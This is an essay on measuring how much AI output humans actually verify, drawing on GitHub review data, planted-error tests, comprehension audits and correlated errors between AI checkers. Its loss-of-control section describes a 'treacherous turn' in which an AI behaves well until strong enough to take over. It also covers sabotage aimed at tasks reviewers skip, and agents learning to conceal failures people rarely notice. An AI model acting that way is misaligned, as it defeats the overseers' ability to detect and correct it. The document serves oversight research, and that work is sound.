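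Anthropic's interpretation is plausible for software, where people can run the finished code to see whether it works. The company acknowledges that the change may be slower or take a different form where checking a result requires as much expertise as producing it. Better logs would help settle the question by recording, for automatically approved sessions, whether the user opened the changed files before accepting them and how often users undid the agent's actions. The data are also from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have since become much more capable.

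### Reviews in AI software projects

Public software projects keep logs of human review that anyone can inspect. GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, records who proposed and reviewed each change, what the reviewers wrote, and when somebody merged the change into the main code. Bodkin and colleagues analysed 2,135 AI-related projects from 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Programmers merged between 54,000 and 162,000 changes in each of these quarters.

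The study counts a change as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted at least one formal review within eight weeks. By this measure, people reviewed about 80% of changes without detected AI use, roughly the same as in early 2024. The monthly rate for changes with detected AI use was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

The gap disappears when the researchers weight each project by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of changes. With that weighting, both rates were about 78% in June 2026. This suggests that the gap comes from projects in which relatively few people merge a lot of AI-written code. Suppose one project has ten contributors and another has one, and each merges 100 AI-written changes. People review 80 of the changes in the larger project and 50 in the smaller. Coverage is 65% of all changes, but weighting the projects by contributors gives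 77%. The 77% figure better describes a typical contributor's habits, but 65% is the right figure for review coverage because that statistic concerns output.

The study separates out 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes merged in one quarter. It calls them fleet operators and assumes they use automation. Reviewers covered about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and fewer than 30% from February 2026. The decline was smaller, to a median of about 40%, in projects active in every quarter studied. The study selected these accounts by volume alone, so the figures don't show how much of their code AI wrote.

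The study's monthly figures can also be combined to give an overall rate, shown in the last two rows of the table.

| Share of merged changes that a person reviewed | January–March 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Detected AI use | None detected | 71.2% |
| High-volume accounts | 49.3% | 19.8% |
| All changes | 76.2% | 68.4% |
| All changes, projects active in every quarter | 76.4% | 78.3% |

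Overall coverage fell by about eight points, almost entirely because of the high-volume accounts. Their share of merged changes rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026, while their review rate fell. Without them, coverage would have fallen only from 77.5% to 77.1%. In the 332 projects active in every quarter, coverage rose slightly. The evidence therefore shows that a few accounts contribute a growing volume of code, most of it not reviewed by people, but it doesn't show a general collapse in review.

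Reviews could become weaker even if coverage stays stable. The study counted the comments reviewers left on specific lines of code, per thousand lines in the changes they reviewed. In early 2024 the rate was 3.96. By June 2026 it had fallen to 36% of that level for changes with detected AI use and to 46% for the others. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers were paying less attention.

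Much of the decline in comments per line comes from longer changes. The study's totals imply that the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 for changes without detected AI use, and was about 770 for changes with it. Reviewers left about 1.4 comments per change in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, a fall of roughly a quarter. Comments per line is a better measure than comments per change if the extra lines need as much scrutiny as the old ones. But the line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers may reasonably skip. Reviewers would also leave fewer comments if the code were better or if an AI reviewer had already pointed out the problems.

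A lack of comments doesn't prove that nobody read the change, either. Outside the high-volume accounts, only 20% to 26% of merged changes had a human comment on a specific line, so at least two thirds of reviewed changes had none. Some of those reviewers will have read every line and found no problems, while others will have just clicked "approve". GitHub's public record shows when a reviewer submitted a review but not how long they spent reading, so Cigna's spreadsheets were more informative on that point.

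### Why detected AI use is a minimum

Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI use in 17% of the changes that programmers submitted in the second quarter of 2026. They looked for markers that tools add to code, such as "Generated with Claude Code", for accounts that belong to coding agents, and for the standard names that some tools give to their working copies of a project. They missed AI use that left no such trace, which can happen when a programmer accepts suggestions while typing, or lets an agent write code on their own computer and submits it under their own name. Some tools, including OpenAI's Codex command-line program, add no marker by default. A common way of merging changes, which combines several steps into one, also erases the markers.

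The group without detected AI use contains an unknown amount of AI-written code, which can make the difference between the groups look too small. In June 2026, the review rate was 78.8% for this group and 71.2% for the group with detected AI use, a gap of 7.6 points. If a third of the changes in the first group also came from AI, and people reviewed them at the lower rate, the review rate for human-written code would be about 83% and the true gap would be over 11 points. Hidden AI use might also help explain why the comment rate fell in both groups, although longer changes and busier reviewers would have the same effect.

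### What logs can't record or leave out

No log field records whether a reviewer was paying attention. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026. If the user doesn't interrupt such a turn, the log looks the same whether they watched the agent work or left. Software could track scrolling, mouse movements or even the reviewer's eyes, but employees might respond by scrolling more, and a person can look at a page while thinking about something else.

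A reviewer's understanding is even harder to record. If two employees each spend six minutes on the same loan refusal letter and approve it, their records are identical even if only one of them knows lending law. To measure the difference, someone has to test them, for example by planting errors or asking them to explain what they approved.

Logs also omit AI use outside the systems that keep them. An employee may paste a customer's file into a chatbot on a private phone, or run a freely available model on a laptop, without creating an entry in the employer's log. Bodkin and colleagues note that tracking AI use on programmers' own machines requires voluntary reporting, internal audits, close monitoring of the machines, or software that guesses whether AI wrote a text.

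Small firms are likely to be missing too, because few have staff to build and maintain an audit trail. Suppose large firms log a million AI outputs, 600,000 of them reviewed by people, while small firms produce another 500,000 and log none. The review rate is 60% among logged outputs, but could be anywhere from 40% to 73% across the whole economy. A statistical office could narrow that range by visiting a random sample of small firms and following a few outputs through each one.

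The best data come from software, where programmers recorded reviews long before they had AI. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes this as a sign that other industries have hardly started to use agents. But the figure comes from one supplier, and many people outside software use AI without an agent. A solicitor might ask a chatbot to draft a contract, email it to a colleague and get the reply "looks fine". The emails are a partial record of the review, but they don't show that AI wrote the draft, how long the colleague spent on it, or whether the client signed the same version.

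## Testing whether human checks catch errors

Records of past mistakes show that qualified people miss errors, but they can't show what share of errors reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, describes a court filing that cited non-existent cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court noticed, and the court's order relied on those cases. Reviewers for leading academic conferences have also accepted papers with fabricated references.

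Testers can measure the detection rate by inserting known errors into work they believe is sound, mixing it with ordinary work and counting the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. They also need to count how often reviewers reject sound work, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Small tests give only rough estimates. If reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%.

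Software can plant errors automatically. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming course in which 917 students used an AI model to write code. When the code passed a set of hidden tests, the software asked the model for up to five faulty versions and gave the student the first one that ran but failed a test. The study can't provide a detection rate because the students saw the failed tests and so knew something was wrong. A company could use the same method without revealing the failures, as long as it removed the planted errors before anyone relied on the code.

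The detection rate depends heavily on which errors the testers choose. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The AI systems quickly found the first set of errors, so Litvak made them subtler, partly by deleting important information. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a similar test on papers in astrophysics and machine learning, found that almost every system caught more errors when the errors were more blatant. A company could therefore raise its detection rate by planting obvious errors, which is a good reason to let an outsider choose them.

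### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people who approve an AI agent's commands catch a planted error. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor recorded whether the tester approved a permission prompt whose text had been changed to a clearly dangerous command. The agent never ran the command.

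Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command they were shown (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 15.8%, calculated from these counts). Anthropic's automated check, an AI classifier that reviews each action before the agent takes it, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
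| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the automated check could have stopped a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers added less than one percentage point. They rejected 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where human review would have helped most. The commands that the check allowed may also have looked less alarming to people.

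Testers also did worse as sessions went on, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. Testers probably got used to clicking "approve", but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, they would make up more of the group still being tested after 50 prompts, which may explain some of the decline.

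Anthropic also reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use. The company considers this a sign of habit, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands users catch, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands.

When Claude presents a plan for approval, however, users reject it 39% of the time. People seem to think harder about a plan, perhaps because it gives them a choice about the project and interrupts them less often. The 39% isn't a detection rate either, since users may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach.

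Anthropic was testing its own product in this experiment, and the results supported a change it wanted to make. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a programmer whose files were at risk. On the other hand, people who know they're being evaluated may take more care than usual. The test covered only one kind of error, the kind Anthropic designed its classifier to block. Anthropic also didn't report how often the testers or the classifier rejected harmless commands in the experiment. An independent group should repeat the experiment with programmers working on their own code.

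### From a detection rate to a verified share

If people reviewed 80% of an agent's commands and caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones they reviewed, the verified share would be 0.8 × 13.6%, or about 11% (about 9% to 13%, using the confidence interval for the detection rate). A company could truthfully report that people review 80% of commands, even though they would stop only about one dangerous command in nine.

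Real coverage may be lower than 80%. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. The company also made the automated check the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, which further lowers the human-verified share of commands. If the experiment's results hold in practice, this change nevertheless stops more dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

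The 11% applies only to dangerous commands in permission prompts. Suppose a firm's AI systems produce equal numbers of commands and contracts, and people review 80% of each. If reviewers catch 13.6% of serious errors in commands and 60% in contracts, the verified share is 29%. Applying the 13.6% catch rate to both would give 11%, which is far too low. If reviewers were worse at contracts than at commands, the same method would give a figure that was too high.

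Detection rates can vary widely even within one profession. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rates were 82% and 46%.

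These radiologists had relevant training and looked at every image, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. That group still caught errors at more than twice the rate of the junior radiologists, so a hospital that applied its rate to junior staff would overestimate how many errors they catch. The study used simulated suggestions and an unusually high error rate, so neither group's rate is a reliable estimate for a working hospital.

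### Less effort when the AI is confident

People may also check less carefully when an AI system seems sure of its answer. For *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements were true. Participants saw the probability OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned to each statement being true, and they could search the web.

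Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. In a second experiment, showing the AI's probability alongside a statement reduced time spent, clicks on a search link and reported use of outside sources by 9% to 11%.

Spending less time on confident answers can be sensible, because the researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities so that about 95% of the statements given a 95% probability were true. But confident answers can still contain many of the errors. Suppose an AI system assigns a 95% probability of being right to 1,000 answers and a 50% probability to another 100. If these probabilities are accurate, each group contains 50 wrong answers. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors in the uncertain group and 10% in the confident group will catch 35% of all errors. A planted-error test should therefore include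 errors in answers that the AI system presents with high confidence.

In the experiment, the loss of effort reduced accuracy only modestly. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it made participants' own judgement 2.7 percentage points less likely to be right on statements that the AI gave less than a 25% chance of being true. They found almost no effect on other statements. Overall, participants were right 72% of the time with the AI's probability and 69% of the time without it.

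When the AI was confident, the fact-checkers would have been right more often if they had always followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in what they had found out themselves. The radiologists made the opposite mistake of following the AI's bad suggestions. Training reviewers to distrust AI might have helped the radiologists but would probably have made the fact-checkers less accurate.

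The revised paper also estimates how human checks would affect a newer model's accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The researchers predict that accuracy would fall to 83% if people saw its assessments but made every decision themselves. The best policy they found would leave 13.9% of the statements to people and improve on the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. They also concern members of the public checking statements from Wikipedia, so experts reviewing work in their own field might improve accuracy more.

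*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how an AI reviewer's effort affects the share of errors it catches. The model reviewed drafts that each contained one wrong figure, with a limit on how many figures it could look up. It caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. People may respond differently, but the result shows why a detection rate is hard to interpret without a record of how much checking the reviewer did.

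### Asking people to explain what they approved

A planted-error test shows whether reviewers notice particular errors. An auditor can test whether they understand the work by asking them to explain it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes doing this at leading AI companies.

The auditors would have technical expertise and access to the company's code, documents and plans. They would choose a contribution, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains a model. The contributors, meaning whoever directed the work and accepted the results, would be responsible for all of it, even if hundreds of AI agents had worked on it. The auditors would prepare without telling the contributors, then call them at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The contributors would explain how the work functions, why they designed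 it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

For each important aspect, at least one contributor would have to answer questions about it adequately, but no one person would have to understand everything. The standard would be strictest for the design, the behaviour of the software and the process that produced it. Contributors would also need to know the results and their analysis well. They wouldn't have to explain the inner workings of an AI model beyond what the field generally understands.

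The auditors would give one of three grades. A pass means the contributors have at least the minimum acceptable understanding of every part examined. A conditional pass means they have to fix a gap in a less important area by a deadline. A significant gap in an important area means failure. The company would have to pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including releases to its own staff, until the contributors had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit could lose its permission to release systems and have to withdraw earlier releases. Contributors could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in place during the appeal.

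With these consequences, a comprehension audit does more than collect statistics, but it also gives people a reason to cheat, for example by studying the code just before the meeting. Bodkin and colleagues reply that contributors would get little notice, and that auditors could ask follow-up questions and look for evidence of what people understood when they approved the work. These measures should expose rehearsed answers, but a capable engineer might learn a lot in two days with an AI tutor. The written record from the time of approval would probably be better evidence than the meeting.

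Another objection is that individuals may be blamed for a company's decision to automate too quickly. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore bar companies from punishing contributors who fail or marking them down in performance reviews. This would protect contributors from formal penalties, but coworkers whose release was delayed would know which team had failed, and its members might still suffer informally.

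Auditors may also have a reason to be lenient if the company pays them or controls their access. The authors suggest mandatory outside audits in which the company can't choose its auditor. This would help, but they acknowledge that few organisations have the expertise to do such audits, and that those few depend mostly on companies' voluntary cooperation. A company under competitive pressure might also weaken its audits over time, so the authors think the strongest protection would be an outside requirement that applied to all competitors.

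Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. A proposed three-month pilot would involve at least two auditors and 22 audits. It would take an estimated total of about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting training and setting up access. The auditors would first grade separately, and the pilot would aim for at least 90% agreement between them. If two experts often disagreed about whether a team understood its own work, the grade would be a poor basis for stopping a release.

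Even a reliable grade would measure how well a team can explain its code, not how often it catches errors. A team might explain its code perfectly and still miss a fault in it, or spot an obvious fault in code it didn't understand. A failed audit still shows that the earlier approval gave little assurance about the parts the team couldn't explain. Auditors could measure detection too by planting an error in a copy of the work and asking the team to review it.

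### How many audits are enough

Suppose a share p of a company's contributions would fail an audit. The chance that a randomly chosen contribution passes is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ if the results are independent. The chance of finding at least one failure, P, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives the number of audits needed:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

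For a 99% chance of finding a failure when 25% of contributions would fail, n is ln(0.01) / ln(0.75), or 16.008, which rounds up to 17 audits. The table shows n before and after rounding for the failure rates and probabilities in the paper. All nine rounded numbers match the paper's.

| Failure rate | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 → 14 | 44.9 → 45 | 89.8 → 90 |
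| 10% | 6.6 → 7 | 21.9 → 22 | 43.7 → 44 |
| 25% | 2.4 → 3 | 8.004 → 9 | 16.008 → 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter are enough only if failures are widespread. If 1% of contributions would fail, a company would need 459 audits for a 99% chance of finding a failure. If all 17 contributions passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16% at 95% confidence. Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend that, when failures are rarer, auditors also look for warning signs, such as little evidence of human review.

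The formula holds only if auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 60%, a failure rate of 25% would look like 15%, and the number of audits needed would rise from 17 to 29. The audits must also be selected at random from across the company. Suppose one of four equally productive teams understands none of its work. Seventeen company-wide random audits would almost certainly reveal this, but 17 audits of one randomly chosen team would have only a 25% chance of doing so.

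### Should checks by AI count?

Some AI researchers already rely on AI to read AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." If AI systems check the code well, a low share of human-verified work may be less worrying than it looks.

Catalini and colleagues warn against this reasoning. In their economic model, cheap AI checks make more work appear affordable to check. But an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI system that did the work, in which case it will approve the mistakes that most need catching. The model represents this with a penalty, κ, that multiplies the rate at which AI systems drift from what people intended.

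The result depends on the size of the penalty, κ. In Economy 1, the invented example in which alignment settled at 0.5, suppose that AI checks halve the gap between automation and affordable checking. Alignment then falls to 0.17 if κ is 10, but rises if κ is below 2. The paper assumes that κ is much greater than 1 but doesn't estimate it. If AI checks appeared to close the gap completely, the equation would predict perfect alignment whatever the penalty. The warning therefore holds only if AI checks that merely appear to work don't count as narrowing the gap in the equation.

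Anthropic's experiment supports automated checking, since its automated check blocked over six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. But the experiment didn't test for blind spots shared by an AI system and its automated check. The designers inserted clearly dangerous commands, while Catalini and colleagues are concerned about mistakes that an AI system makes because it wrongly classifies them as correct.

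Anthropic also looked for real mistakes in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. Users chose their own mode, however, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. An AI model graded the harm, and it could have missed the same problems as the automated check.

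### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Several recent studies have measured how often different models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for the best single model.

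In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, so the nine provided as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent models. The comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8, so people also share errors, but less than these models do. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

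Using a checker from a different developer may help less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same claims. They give a formula for how often both accept a false claim, which for two models with the same error rate e and an error correlation of ρ is:

e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept 4%. Using one method of reading models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across families. Both models would accept 9.8% of false claims at a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% at 0.26. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each model's error rate would reduce the share to 4.2%. In this example, improving the models' accuracy helps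 much more than choosing models from different families.

The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another method of reading the models, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

Combining models can still work well when a flag from any one of them is enough to mark a problem. The best AI system in Litvak's test caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, but all 11 together caught 93. If the systems' misses had been independent, all 11 would have missed fewer than one error in 6,000, so they clearly tended to miss some of the same errors. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, such as a missing statement that the researchers had reported every measure they used.

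This approach produces more objections for someone to check. The best single system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms. A majority vote would reduce false alarms but would also discard correct objections that only one system raised, which helps explain why voting did so badly in the Colombian study.

The hardest errors for an AI checker to catch may be those that require information it doesn't have. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs that counted as errors only under the conventions of a particular industry, such as using a fixed 365-day year to divide an insurance premium. AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model family and how much specialist knowledge the bug required. A human reviewer who knew insurance might notice the premium error immediately, while a general programmer might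 not.

Studies of correlated errors mostly use short questions with fixed answers, and many of the models they test are older or less capable than the best current ones. The answer format also affects the results. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covered 67 models, found that one set of difficult science questions had almost no questions that every model got wrong when the models chose from a list of answers, but had some when the models wrote their own. Most work that people review is closer to writing an answer than choosing one.

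An AI checker that shares blind spots with the system it checks can still catch more errors than people do. Suppose an AI system makes 100 serious errors and the checker misses 40 of them because of shared blind spots. If it catches 89% of the other 60, it stops about 53 errors. People who caught 13.6% of all 100 would stop about 14. The AI checker would catch fewer errors than these people only if shared blind spots made it miss more than about 85% of the errors. But it would miss the same 40 every time, in every company that used it, and a person with the right knowledge might catch some of them.

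AI-checked output, like machine-checked proofs, should therefore have a separate figure and its own detection rate, even when AI checks work better than human ones. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding of AI research unless someone shows that the review is adequate. To test this, researchers could collect real mistakes that an AI system made and experts discovered only later. They could then give the work containing those mistakes to AI checkers and to people who haven't been told about them, and record which mistakes each group catches.

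## What the figures can say about loss of human control

Loss of human control means that people can no longer reliably notice, correct or stop what AI systems do. Some researchers worry that this would happen suddenly, and others that it would happen gradually. A falling verified share would be a likely symptom of a gradual loss, but a sudden loss might happen without such a fall.

### Sudden takeover

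In the sudden account, AI systems whose goals conflict with people's seize power before anyone can respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith among those who have described such a takeover. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls one version a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak, because people would shut it down or retrain it if it didn't, and turns against them once it is strong enough to succeed.

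If an AI system planned to take control but worked normally until it acted, reviewers would find few errors in its work before then. Tests with planted errors would also give normal results, because they measure how well people catch ordinary mistakes. The share of AI-driven economic activity verified by humans could stay high until the day of the takeover.

In this account, how people choose what to review matters more than how much they review. Suppose people review 60% of an AI system's tasks, and the system sabotages one task. If they choose tasks at random, there is a 60% chance that they review the sabotaged one. If they always skip routine tasks, the system can sabotage a routine task, and the chance drops to zero even though review coverage is still 60%.

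### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the main text on the gradual account, argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and governments through a series of small improvements in AI, without any takeover. All three systems serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human workers. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that need shrinks. Competition speeds this up, since a firm that insists on strict human oversight is slower and more expensive than its rivals.

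*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how humans might lose control inside an institution. Managers come to see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. Employees then lose the skill to judge the AI's decisions, so they can no longer contest them, and the institution can't easily go back to relying on human judgement.

The gradual account therefore predicts a falling verified share, as does the economic model of Catalini and colleagues. But review coverage doesn't have to fall with it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI agents working alone. If the person in such a team accepts nearly everything the AI proposes, the team's work may drift away from what people value. Review coverage would still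 be 100% because a person signs off every item, so only the detection rate would show the problem.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it, so a period of dependence on AI or delegation to it doesn't qualify. A company that has stopped reading its AI-written code has only delegated the work if it could hire engineers and start reading again within a month. If nobody is left who can read the code, the company is much closer to losing control. Its verified share might be 5% in both cases, so a forecaster also needs to know how long it would take to restore human review.

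Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money they spend without supervision. Both measures resemble a verified share limited to high-stakes decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the decline in human control may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority, and proposes looking for it in data collected over many years. A consistent series is more useful for this than a single very accurate figure.

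*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Forecasters who extend a fall in the verified share to zero are assuming that nobody will react to it. But if weak oversight caused expensive failures, companies might bring reviewers back or stop using some systems, and the share would recover.

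### Keeping control without reading the output

People control many things they don't inspect. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. They point out that a teacher can be in control of a class without any physical means of controlling it. In their view, people can lose control at a lower level but keep it at a higher one. For example, a shopkeeper who never reads the orders an AI agent sends to suppliers has given up control of the orders, but still controls the shop if the shelves are full, costs are within budget and the shopkeeper can switch the agent off.

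In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are many forms of control between approving every action and having no oversight, including audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and circuit breakers that halt a system automatically. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. On this view, the share of activity that humans verify could fall a long way without any loss of control.

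Limits on what an AI agent can do can make the share of its work that humans verify almost irrelevant to some kinds of harm. Suppose an agent issues refunds for a retailer, and the payment system blocks payouts above a total of $50,000 a day. If the agent goes wrong and staff notice after three days, the retailer loses at most $150,000, whether people normally review 90% of refunds or none. Making the retailer liable for the agent's mistakes gives it a reason to set the limit sensibly. This approach works badly for an agent that gives medical advice, because a payment system can't cap the harm to patients.

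The power to stop a system is also of little use if nobody knows when to use it. Chin and colleagues say that control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A stop button covers only intervening. If the retailer's staff took 60 days to notice the faulty refunds, the possible loss would be $3 million even with a working stop button.

A company could test how well its staff can control its AI agents by running unannounced drills in which an agent starts to misbehave in a harmless way. It would measure how long staff take to notice the misbehavior, how long they take to stop it, and what the agent does in the meantime. If those times stayed short while the share of AI work that people review fell, the fall would be much less worrying.

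### Why overseers may get worse

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using AI agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them, which it summarises as "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise and the less they know about the situation when they have to take over.

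Mitchell and colleagues think that AI agents make this worse in several ways. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can read them. Its user has to get a job done and supervise the agent at the same time, and repeated requests for approval lead people to stop paying attention.

They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results, and a tired user tends to approve anything that sounds confident and is easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, training rewards confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next user less likely to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it. An agent might also learn which failures people rarely notice and conceal them.

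The paper answers three objections. It argues that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions. It accepts that better explanations and logs would help, but says that tired users rarely read them in detail and that explanations can be wrong. It rejects the idea that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because that depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

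Much of the evidence is indirect. It includes developers' reports of boredom, research on older forms of automation, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. A more direct test would follow the same reviewers for a year or more, test them with planted errors every few months, and compare them with reviewers who spend part of each week working without AI.

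Such a test would need two sets of errors, a fixed set of old ones and a set made by current systems, because a detection rate can also fall when the errors get harder to find. Import AI summarises a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, on using AI agents to do AI safety research. According to the paper, errors in this work are likely to be harder to identify than errors in human research, because training favours results that people approve of, agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think of, and some arguments may be too difficult for people to follow. If reviewers kept catching the same share of the old errors but a smaller share of the new ones, the work would have become harder to check. If they caught a smaller share of both, the reviewers would probably have got worse.

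Mitchell and colleagues also suggest signs to look for in logs. Review times may fall while approval rates stay the same, or review times may stay the same while the work becomes more complicated. Reviewers may stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are easier to collect than test results but more ambiguous, since an experienced reviewer may also be quick. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could use for other purposes.

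### How much a fall should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that human control over AI is eroding, and then learns that review coverage has fallen. If control is eroding, the forecaster would expect such a fall with a probability of 0.9. But coverage would probably fall even if good automated checks were replacing people, say with a probability of 0.7. (All the probabilities in this example are illustrative and don't come from data.) By Bayes' rule, the new probability of erosion is:

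(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.74 = 24%

The fall barely changes the forecast, because both explanations predict it.

Now suppose that reviewers also catch fewer planted errors than they used to. This has a probability of 0.8 if control is eroding and 0.2 if it isn't. If the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know which explanation is true, the probability of erosion rises to 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.112), or 56%. If reviewers catch as many planted errors as before, the probability falls to 7%.

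| Evidence | Probability that control is eroding |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Coverage falls | 24% |
| Coverage falls and detection falls | 56% |
| Coverage falls and detection holds steady | 7% |

The detection test accounts for nearly all of the change in the probability. Without any information about coverage, a fall in detection would raise the probability from 20% to 50%.

The assumption of independence matters, though. If a company moves most checking to machines, the remaining reviewers may get out of practice even though the automated checks work well. Suppose that when coverage falls, the probability that detection also falls is 0.85 if control is eroding and 0.5 if it isn't. If both fall, the probability of erosion then rises to only 35%. To reach a firmer conclusion, the forecaster would need to know how well the automated checks work.

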